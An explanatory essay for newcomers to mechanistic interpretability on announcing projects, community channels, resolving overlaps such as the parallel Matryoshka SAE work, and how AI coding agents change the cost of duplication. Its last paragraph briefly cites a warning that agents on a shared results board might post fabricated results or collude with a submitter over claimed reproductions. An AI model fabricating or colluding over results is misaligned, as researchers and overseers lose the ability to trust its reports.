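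If an announcement raised the chance of being scooped from 3 to 20 percent, and being scooped reduced a paper's citations by 21 percent, the expected loss would be 0.17 × 0.21, or just under 4 percent of citations. Finding one good collaborator or avoiding one duplicate project could easily outweigh that. But the 21 percent applies to teams that had finished their projects. Someone scooped after two weeks may abandon the project and have no paper, though they will have lost only two weeks of work.

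Hill and Stein also studied teams that were scooped after collecting data but before depositing a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to go from data to deposit than teams scooped later. They used the time to add structures and write more about what the protein does, which made up for some of the lost credit. An interpretability researcher can adapt similarly, and much faster, by testing the published result on another model or explaining where it fails.

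The penalty for publishing second should be smaller in interpretability than in structural biology. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper adds little beyond confirmation, while two interpretability projects on the same question often use different models and methods. But growing a protein crystal takes months, while a rival can copy many interpretability experiments in an afternoon. Lin and colleagues observed that with current AI models, starting a research project often takes a few dollars and a well-written prompt. This makes an announced idea easier to take, but an accidental duplicate also wastes less.

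Phang and colleagues wrote that working in public gave outsiders ample opportunity to publish EleutherAI's ideas without credit, and that better-funded labs could carry out some of those ideas faster. EleutherAI tried to correct the record by citing its members' tweets and blogging about findings it didn't write up as papers. This didn't always work, but the group decided that the benefits of openness were worth the loss. It didn't report how often it had been scooped.

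Secrecy can also hurt the quality of research. Hill and Stein found that in the most competitive races, scientists deposited their structures about two months faster and did lower-quality work. Newcomers who fear that someone is secretly working on the same project have the same reason to rush.

Early structural biologists had an honour system of leaving alone any project they knew a colleague was doing, but it broke down as the field became larger and more competitive. Announcements in interpretability depend on the same kind of restraint, so newcomers shouldn't count on strangers to respect a claim to a project, especially a vague or old one.

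### Where newcomers can post

Reaching the right readers matters far more than posting early. In the example of the 12-week project, an announcement after two weeks cut another person's wasted work from six weeks to less than a day, assuming that person saw it. If only one in ten such people sees it and the rest learn of the project when it ends, the average waste is about 5.4 weeks, whether the author posts on the first day or after two weeks.

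The Mechanistic Interpretability Discord began in 2023 as an attempt to bring newcomers together. That year, a project on how language models carry out searches was the first choice of 46 people at AI Safety Camp, far more than it could take. One of the camp's organisers had said a shortage of project proposals was a main bottleneck. The server's founder, Victor, thought many interpretability projects needed little experience. He invited people who had missed out to form their own teams and offered to lead the first project himself. The server's project-ideas channel linked to Nanda's list of open problems, so newcomers could find both a question and collaborators there.

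Some readers asked why these newcomers couldn't use EleutherAI's Discord, which already had more than 22,000 members and several interpretability channels. Supporters of the new server answered that EleutherAI's was good for keeping up with research but discouraged beginners' questions and wasn't meant for small projects. Victor said he would consider the new one a success if it led to some extra projects, even if it later became inactive and the teams moved to private chats. That would be good for the people involved, but private chats would hide their projects from everyone else.

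About three years later, Victor and a fellow organiser, Burny, asked for funding on Manifund, a site where donors support charitable projects. They reported that the server had over 3,000 members but had never been very active for its size. They wanted to run more research projects and hackathons, continue the reading group, and produce a wiki, a newsletter and explanatory videos. They asked for $100,000 to $180,000 for both of them to work full-time for a year, with cheaper part-time options. They acknowledged that people might not want to use the server, or that it might become busy without producing good research.

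EleutherAI's server is more active, though much less so than its membership suggests. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 monthly active members. The organisation still coordinates its projects mainly through the public server, and asks people who want to learn about AI research to mostly observe, which is enough to check for overlap. Each sizeable project can have its own open channel, which Phang and colleagues compared to an informal newsletter, and members share failed experiments there that they might never publish.

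EleutherAI had no good way to bring in the newcomers who kept arriving on its server wanting to contribute. A conversation in the server's off-topic channel led to the Summer of Open AI Research, a short online program first held in August 2025. EleutherAI expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. It accepted 142 people for 12 projects, or about 12 people per project, and 99 were still active at the end. If even a few people on the same team would otherwise have started similar projects alone, the program prevented some duplication. It has since become an annual event.

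The Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack developed around shared software. The maintainers of SAE Lens, a library for training and studying SAEs, send users there for support. MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub*, a page of resources from around late 2023, listed only this Slack as a place to find collaborators. People who use the same tool often work on related questions, so a request for help with a bug can reveal an unexpected overlap between their projects.

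In April 2026, Lin and colleagues reprinted two introductions from a Slack, probably this one, since Chanin also maintains SAE Lens. Michael Kenney, a physical scientist, had applied a technique from systems biology to attribution graphs. Zach Goldfine, who was still taking an introductory interpretability course, had built a tool for repeating published experiments on other models. He had tried it on a recent Anthropic paper and asked others to contribute replications. Both shared work that was finished enough for others to try, and readers outside the Slack could see their posts in the newsletter.

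The table shows what was happening in the main channels in 2026.

| Channel | Activity | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI Discord | More than 200 active members a month | Following current research projects |
| Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack | Probably the source of newcomers' posts in April | Getting help with tools and showing first results |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Discord | Over 3,000 members, few of them active | Joining the reading group |
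| Cohere Labs interpretability channel | Listed with two named leads | Asking beginners' questions |

Cohere Labs' #ml-understanding channel is part of an AI company's open research community. Its leads promise beginner-friendly sessions, so it is a useful alternative for people whom EleutherAI asks to observe.

Reading groups let newcomers talk with the person most likely to know about follow-up work, which text channels rarely do. The Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group on the Discord meets weekly, invites authors to discuss their papers, and records the sessions. A newcomer who wants to extend one of those papers can ask its author whether anyone else is already doing so. Some members have also formed research collaborations through the group.

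However, the group's way of choosing papers can lead members towards similar projects. According to an early invitation, *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group*, organisers shortlist four or five papers each week and members vote for one. The winner is likely to be a paper that many people were already excited about, and everyone who attends hears the same ideas for further work. Organisers could reserve one session a month for a paper that lost the vote. Groups can also add variety by letting anyone suggest a paper or lead a session, as the weekly *Mechanistic Interpretability (ML) Reading Group* does on Google Meet.

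### Turning chat into a record

Chat works well for quick questions but is a poor record of who is doing what, because announcements soon scroll out of sight. Phang and colleagues counted Discord's searchable history as an advantage, and it does help people who are already on the right server and know which words to search for. But a newcomer who searches the web or the research literature is unlikely to find the announcement. In 2022 Slack began hiding messages more than 90 days old from groups on its free plan, so an announcement there could disappear before a four-month project ended.

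The community is also divided among several servers, and nobody reads all of them. If each of three channels reaches 10 percent of the people who might start the same project, posting in all three reaches at most 30 percent, and less if their readers overlap. Opening another server usually divides readers further. The overview of Discord research groups mentions many dead servers, most of which never became popular, and any project announcements posted there are now of little use.

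Organisers have tried several ways to keep information from disappearing. According to the same overview, most groups give each topic its own channel and keep some kind of log of what everyone is working on. The Mechanistic Interpretability Discord's reading group publishes a list of past papers, and its organisers have started a wiki. Lin and colleagues launched Interpretability Explorer in April 2026 because people kept asking them what the latest tools were and whether anyone had extended or replicated a particular paper. It is a public map of tools, papers and replications, grouped by topic. Anyone can add an entry, and each entry has its own link.

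A map like this mainly helps people find finished work. Newsletters are better for work in progress because an editor collects new notices and sends them to people who don't follow the chat. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* had seven issues between January and mid-October 2026, with gaps of three to twelve weeks. A project notice could reach readers about a month late, which is still early enough to prevent most of the duplicated work on a three-month project. But the editors choose what to include, and they tend to feature tools and results that people can already try.

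Newcomers can avoid most of these problems by putting the full announcement on a public page they can edit, such as a forum post or a code repository, and sharing the link in two or three channels. If Bailey's spreadsheet or another list includes the question, they can add the link there too. When the project ends, they have only one page to update, and anyone who follows an old link will see that the question is free again.

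## Deciding what to do when two projects overlap

Suppose the newcomer who announced the test of ambiguous words gets a reply a week later from someone three weeks into almost the same experiment. They can stop, merge their projects, divide the question, carry on separately, or turn one project into a replication of the other. Before choosing, each should send the other a paragraph giving the exact question, the model, the method, what is finished and when the rest will be. Some projects will turn out not to overlap, because two people who both say they work on "SAEs and word meaning" may be running different experiments.

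### What favours each choice

| Choice | Makes most sense when |
|---|---|
| Stop | The other person is close to finishing the same experiment and the newcomer has barely started |
| Merge | Both are at an early stage and each has something the other lacks |
| Divide the question | It has parts that don't depend on each other |
| Continue separately | The methods differ and the answer is uncertain, or both are nearly done |
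| Replicate | The other project is finished and people are likely to rely on its result |

The newcomer's goal for the project can override all of this. Someone doing a project for practice has no reason to stop, since they don't need to be first, but someone who needs a paper for a job application should think harder about whether to continue. A newcomer who does stop should send the other person whatever they have. Mixed results on five words would save that person a day or two, and would otherwise be lost.

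A merger gives a newcomer a collaborator who already understands the problem, but it can also leave them with a small part in somebody else's paper. It's easier to agree on authorship before anyone shares code. When projects merge, the field also loses an independent check. Tsvetkova made a similar point in *Experiment commensurability does not necessitate research consolidation*, which responded to a proposal for more integrated experiments in the social and behavioural sciences. Tsvetkova supported making experiments easier to compare, but had reservations about research in large teams and wanted independent efforts to preserve diversity and adversarial debate. Two interpretability researchers can keep most of the benefit of independent work by running their experiments separately and merging only when they write up.

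Dividing the topic works best if each person has a question they can answer alone. In the example, one could test English words on several models while the other tests several languages on one model. If one trains the SAEs and the other analyses them, neither can finish without the other, so they have in effect merged their projects.

People who continue separately can agree to post their results in the same week and cite each other. The evidence on scooping showed that coming second does less harm than most scientists fear, and posting together removes most of that harm. They should also avoid discussing results until both have written theirs down. Otherwise one may keep adjusting an analysis until it matches the other's, and their agreement will be weak evidence that the result is right.

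Replication is the natural choice for a newcomer who learns that another team has already published the answer. It's best to rerun the original code unchanged and only then vary the model or the data, because a failure after several changes at once is hard to interpret. Biologists have run into this problem. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative carried out 143 independent replications of 56 laboratory experiments, and the results often failed to match the originals. According to *Better Ways to Evaluate Research Results* in Issues in Science and Technology, researchers who were asked why almost always blamed differences in protocol, even where several replications with different protocols agreed with one another. An interpretability researcher can usually rule out that explanation in an afternoon by rerunning the first team's code, if it was released.

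### Two teams invent Matryoshka SAEs

The best-documented overlap in interpretability concerns a flaw in SAEs called feature absorption. In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima described an example in a small model trained on children's stories. A small SAE had a component that was active on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a larger SAE, the matching component was not active on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" component covered that word. Training penalises the use of many components, and one component that means "Lily, who is female" incurs a smaller penalty than two. Anyone who relied on the general component would wrongly conclude that the model didn't treat Lily as female.

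Nabeshima's remedy was to make the early components do their job without help. The components are put in order, and training asks the SAE to rebuild each activation several times, using only the first few components, then more of them, and finally all of them. If x is the activation and x̂ₘ is the version rebuilt from the first m components, training minimises the sum of the errors

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

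over several values of m, while still limiting how many components are active. An early component for female words can't leave "Lily" to a later one, because the later one is missing from some of the sums. The smaller SAEs sit inside the larger ones like Russian dolls, hence the name Matryoshka SAE.

Someone who had been working on a very similar project soon commented on the post, saying they planned to publish in a week. They had already seen large reductions in absorption on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and asked whether Nabeshima wanted to collaborate "or otherwise at least coordinate on not doing duplicate work". The commenter was almost certainly Bart Bussmann, whose team published such results the following week. Nabeshima replied that several independent validations also seemed valuable, and suggested a call.

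Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) explained in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* that they and another team had worked independently and in parallel and had picked the same name. Both teams had adapted a 2022 technique called Matryoshka representation learning and taken the name from it. Their versions differed considerably in the details.

| | Nabeshima | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
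|---|---|---|
| Nested sizes | Ten per training step, nine of them random | Five, fixed in advance |
| Limit on active components | A penalty for using them | A set average number per token |
| Order of components | Re-sorted during training by how much each contributed | Left to training |
| Language model | Four layers, trained on children's stories | Gemma 2 2B |
| Text used to train the SAE | 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) | 500 million tokens |
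| Main tests | Artificial data with known features, and comparison with small SAEs | Standard SAE benchmarks |

In Nabeshima's tests on artificial data, where the true features were known, the Matryoshka SAE recovered them on most runs, while an ordinary SAE developed the expected gaps. In the stories model, a large Matryoshka SAE still had a component that tracked the general one for female words, with a correlation of 0.98. The nearest match in an ordinary SAE of the same size responded only to variants of "she".

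The other team showed that the method worked on a much more realistic model. They used a test based on the first letters of words and measured absorption rates of about 0.03 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.29 for the larger ordinary ones. They also reported that probing results were mixed and confusing, and that automated ratings of the components' interpretability barely changed. They called the overlap "a natural replication in both directions".

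The two efforts then merged. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) combined the artificial data, the stories model and the Gemma benchmarks, and was presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Bussmann and Nabeshima were joint first authors and tossed a coin to decide whose name came first. The new Gemma SAEs had 65,536 components. With an average of 40 active at a time, they had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard design. They explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 72, and took about 50 percent longer to train. This time they also did better than the standard design on probing.

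With two versions, the joint team could also test which details mattered. Random and fixed sizes performed about the same, but fixed sizes did slightly better on some tests, so the team used them for its main experiment. The second post and the joint paper also took up at least four of the 14 limitations and open questions listed at the end of Nabeshima's post: larger models and more data, a fixed limit on active components, the choice of nested sizes, and whether to weight some sizes more heavily than others.

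Some work was still done twice. Each team designed and coded its own version, and the second post proposed two further experiments that Nabeshima had already tried. One was to leave the components unsorted, which made little difference, as Nabeshima reported in a comment under the original post. The other was to stop the larger nested SAEs from influencing how the smaller ones learned. This had made the later components much harder to interpret, according to a comment on the second post, evidently also by Nabeshima. The joint team later tested this second change properly, got mixed results and dropped it.

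In the post, Nabeshima cited earlier work by Bussmann's team and asked whether the two methods would learn the same features. Messaging that team, the last step in the check described earlier, could have revealed the overlap before either team published. A project list inside MATS probably wouldn't have revealed it, because Bussmann's team was based there but Nabeshima was funded by a separate grant.

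Both teams assumed that a small SAE learns a clean version of a general feature, so having two versions of the method didn't protect either team from that assumption being wrong. In a comment collected in *All of chanind's Comments + Replies*, chanind reported that it fails even in a very simple case with one general feature and two specific ones. An SAE with a single component learned the general feature with some of each specific one mixed in. chanind expected any Matryoshka SAE to have this problem. Nabeshima replied that it was hard to know how much this mattered in real language models, where nobody knows the true features, and that a little mixing might be acceptable.

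*Feature Hedging* (2025), whose code is in chanind's repository, later studied both this mixing and absorption in Matryoshka SAEs. Adjusting the weight of each nested size improved the balance between the two problems but eliminated neither. So a critic with a three-feature example had found something that two full implementations of the method missed.

Neither team seems to have lost much credit. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, credited both original posts for the method. But this case was unusually easy to resolve because both teams were nearly finished, their tests complemented each other, and both responded generously. Two newcomers who each have half a project and the same deadline will find an overlap harder to resolve.

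### What a second attempt is worth

A simple model helps to compare a duplicate with a fresh question. Let V be the value of an answer, and suppose each of two independent attempts finds it with probability p. The second attempt makes a difference only if it succeeds and the first fails, so on average it adds

p(1 − p)V

If p is 0.3, that is 0.21V. A new question with the same chance of success and an answer worth W adds 0.3W, which is more if W is greater than 0.7V. In general, the new question is better if W is greater than (1 − p)V.

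Duplicating a project makes more sense when the question is hard. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, a fresh question must be worth more than 90 percent as much as the original to be a better choice than a second attempt. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance, the fresh question only needs to be worth more than 10 percent as much. Newcomers tend to crowd onto easy questions, where a second attempt adds the least compared with working on a fresh question.

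The comparison also assumes that the newcomer is as likely to succeed on the fresh question as on the popular one, which may be optimistic if the fresh question lacks tools or a mentor. With a 20 percent chance on the fresh question and 30 percent on the popular one, the fresh question is better only if W is above 1.05V, so duplicating is slightly better when the two questions are equally valuable.

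**Similar methods.** Two people who use the same SAEs and the same words will often succeed or fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between their outcomes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The second attempt then adds

(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)V

A correlation of 0.5 halves the gain to about 0.11V, and a fresh question needs to be worth only 0.35V.

The basic formula assigns no value to a second success, although an answer is more credible when two people reach it separately. If agreement is worth an extra cV, independent attempts are worth a further p²cV, and the fresh question must be worth more than (1 − p + cp)V to be the better choice.

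| Methods | Extra value if both succeed | A second attempt adds | A fresh question is better if worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 0.21V | 0.70V |
| Similar (ρ = 0.5) | None | 0.11V | 0.35V |
| Independent | 0.5V | 0.26V | 0.85V |
| Similar (ρ = 0.5) | 0.1V | 0.12V | 0.42V |

The last row gives agreement a lower value because two similar projects can share a mistake, as the Matryoshka teams did. All the rows use a 30 percent chance of success.

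A second attempt is worth as much as an equally promising fresh question of the same value only if c is at least 1, meaning that confirming the answer is worth at least as much as finding it. This condition is demanding, but some results meet it, such as the parallel failures that helped turn the DeepMind team away from SAEs. Checking a result that may redirect a whole team for a year could easily be worth more than a fresh answer to a minor question.

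By the time people discover an overlap, the two projects rarely have equal prospects. Suppose the other person's early results have raised their chance of success to 80 percent, while the newcomer's is still 30 percent. The newcomer's attempt now adds 0.3 × 0.2 × V, or 0.06V. The newcomer should compare this with a fresh project by the value each adds per week of remaining work, ignoring the weeks already spent. If the newcomer needs only two more weeks and a fresh project would take ten, finishing adds 0.03V a week and the fresh project adds 0.03W a week, so the newcomer should finish unless the fresh question is worth more than the current one. Bussmann's team was about a week from publishing when Nabeshima's post appeared, so finishing was the obvious choice.

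At the other extreme, two newcomers might run the refusal experiment on the same new model with the original requests. If each has a 90 percent chance of success and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, the second project adds less than 1 percent of V for the field, though both newcomers may learn a lot.

Documented cases of this kind are hard to find, probably because people who discover that they have repeated a finished result seldom write about it. The closest is the test of an SAE's starting point on Apollo Research's list, a question that a published appendix had already answered. Anyone who spent two weeks on that test without seeing the reply that pointed this out would have wasted most of that time. The public record therefore makes overlaps look more productive than they are, because it includes cases like the Matryoshka one, which led to a conference paper, but tends to omit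 wasted work.

### How credit divides researchers between approaches

Philosophers of science have studied the same trade-off for whole communities. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher asked how scientists should be spread across rival methods for solving one problem. If each picks the method most likely to work, they all pick the same one, although the community would do better with a few people on the alternatives. Kitcher argued that personal ambition can correct this, because a scientist who wants the credit will avoid a crowded method, where many others might solve the problem first.

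Suppose method A has a 30 percent chance of answering a question and method B has a 20 percent chance. Assume that two people using the same method succeed or fail together, and that A and B succeed independently of each other. If both people choose A, the chance of answering the question is 30 percent. If one switches to B, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent.

Now suppose that whoever finishes first gets all the credit and that both people are equally likely to finish first. If both use A, each has a 15 percent chance of getting the credit. If one switches to B, that person has a 20 percent chance of succeeding and keeps the credit unless the other also succeeds and finishes earlier, so their chance of getting the credit is 0.2 × 0.85, or 17 percent. The switch helps both that person and the field, even though B is the weaker method.

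Michael Strevens used similar reasoning in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) to explain why scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Making the same discovery again adds little for society, so a rule that gives no credit for second place encourages people to choose work that is likely to add something.

This theory only partly fits newcomers to interpretability. Ambition spreads people out only if they know roughly how many others are using each method and how likely it is to work, and most newcomers know neither. Many also care less about being first than about learning a technique or impressing a particular mentor, and a crowded topic may suit both aims. Newcomers' projects therefore probably overlap more than the theory predicts, and better project announcements would help ambition spread them out.

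The priority rule also gives people little reason to confirm results. Interpretability results can depend on the model, the data and dozens of small choices, so a second success under different conditions is often useful. Mentors and programs can partly correct this incentive by treating a careful replication as a full project when they assess applicants.

### AI agents and the cost of duplication

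AI coding agents make a duplicated project much cheaper. They can write the experiment, run it and draft the plots, and Lin and colleagues observed that a few dollars are often enough to start. This makes replication more attractive to a newcomer who discovers an overlap, because an agent can rerun the other team's code overnight and the newcomer can decide what to do next after seeing the result.

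A group can waste more effort on duplicates even when each project takes less effort, as the earlier example of 40 people choosing at random among 200 questions shows. If each person does one project, about four projects go to questions already taken. If agents let each person do ten projects with the same total effort, the group covers about 173 questions instead of 36, but about 227 of the 400 projects are duplicates. Even though each duplicate takes a tenth of the effort, together they waste about six times as much as before. Somebody also has to read all 400 write-ups, and agents haven't made that reading ten times faster.

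People don't choose projects at random, and AI may make their choices more alike. In an experiment that *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites, people who brainstormed with a language model produced a less varied set of ideas than people who worked without one. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI help made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. The survey *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) cites a large-scale analysis in which AI-assisted research covered a narrower range of topics and clustered more around already prominent questions, while individual researchers became more productive.

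This evidence suggests that a newcomer who asks a popular model for a project idea should expect others to have received much the same one. However, none of it measures duplication among interpretability newcomers, and the large-scale analysis covers AI-assisted research in general, not coding agents. Asking for 20 ideas and choosing one at random would help a little, but bringing a question from another field would help more.

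A second attempt is also worth less if both people use the same model to design and analyse their experiments. The model may lead both into the same mistake, which raises ρ and makes their agreement less informative. The survey warns of these shared blind spots when one kind of model both generates ideas and evaluates them. Someone who wants to confirm a result obtained with one company's agent should use another company's agent or write the key analysis by hand.

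Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, argue that large numbers of agents will repeat each other's experiments unless they can see what others have tried. They propose a shared board where independently owned agents post their models, settings, intermediate results and attempts to reproduce earlier work. When one agent reproduces another's result, both would earn a reward for the confirmation, which the priority rule does not reward. The board is part of a proposed test system, and the case for its benefits still rests on argument.

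A board of this kind could suit interpretability better than a claims column, because people rarely bother to add a line to a spreadsheet, but an agent could post its question, model and method automatically at the start of every run. Oyama and colleagues also warn that participants might flood the board with fabricated results, or that the submitter of a result might collude with the agent that claims to have reproduced it. Whoever ran the board would need to rerun a random sample of entries before paying rewards.
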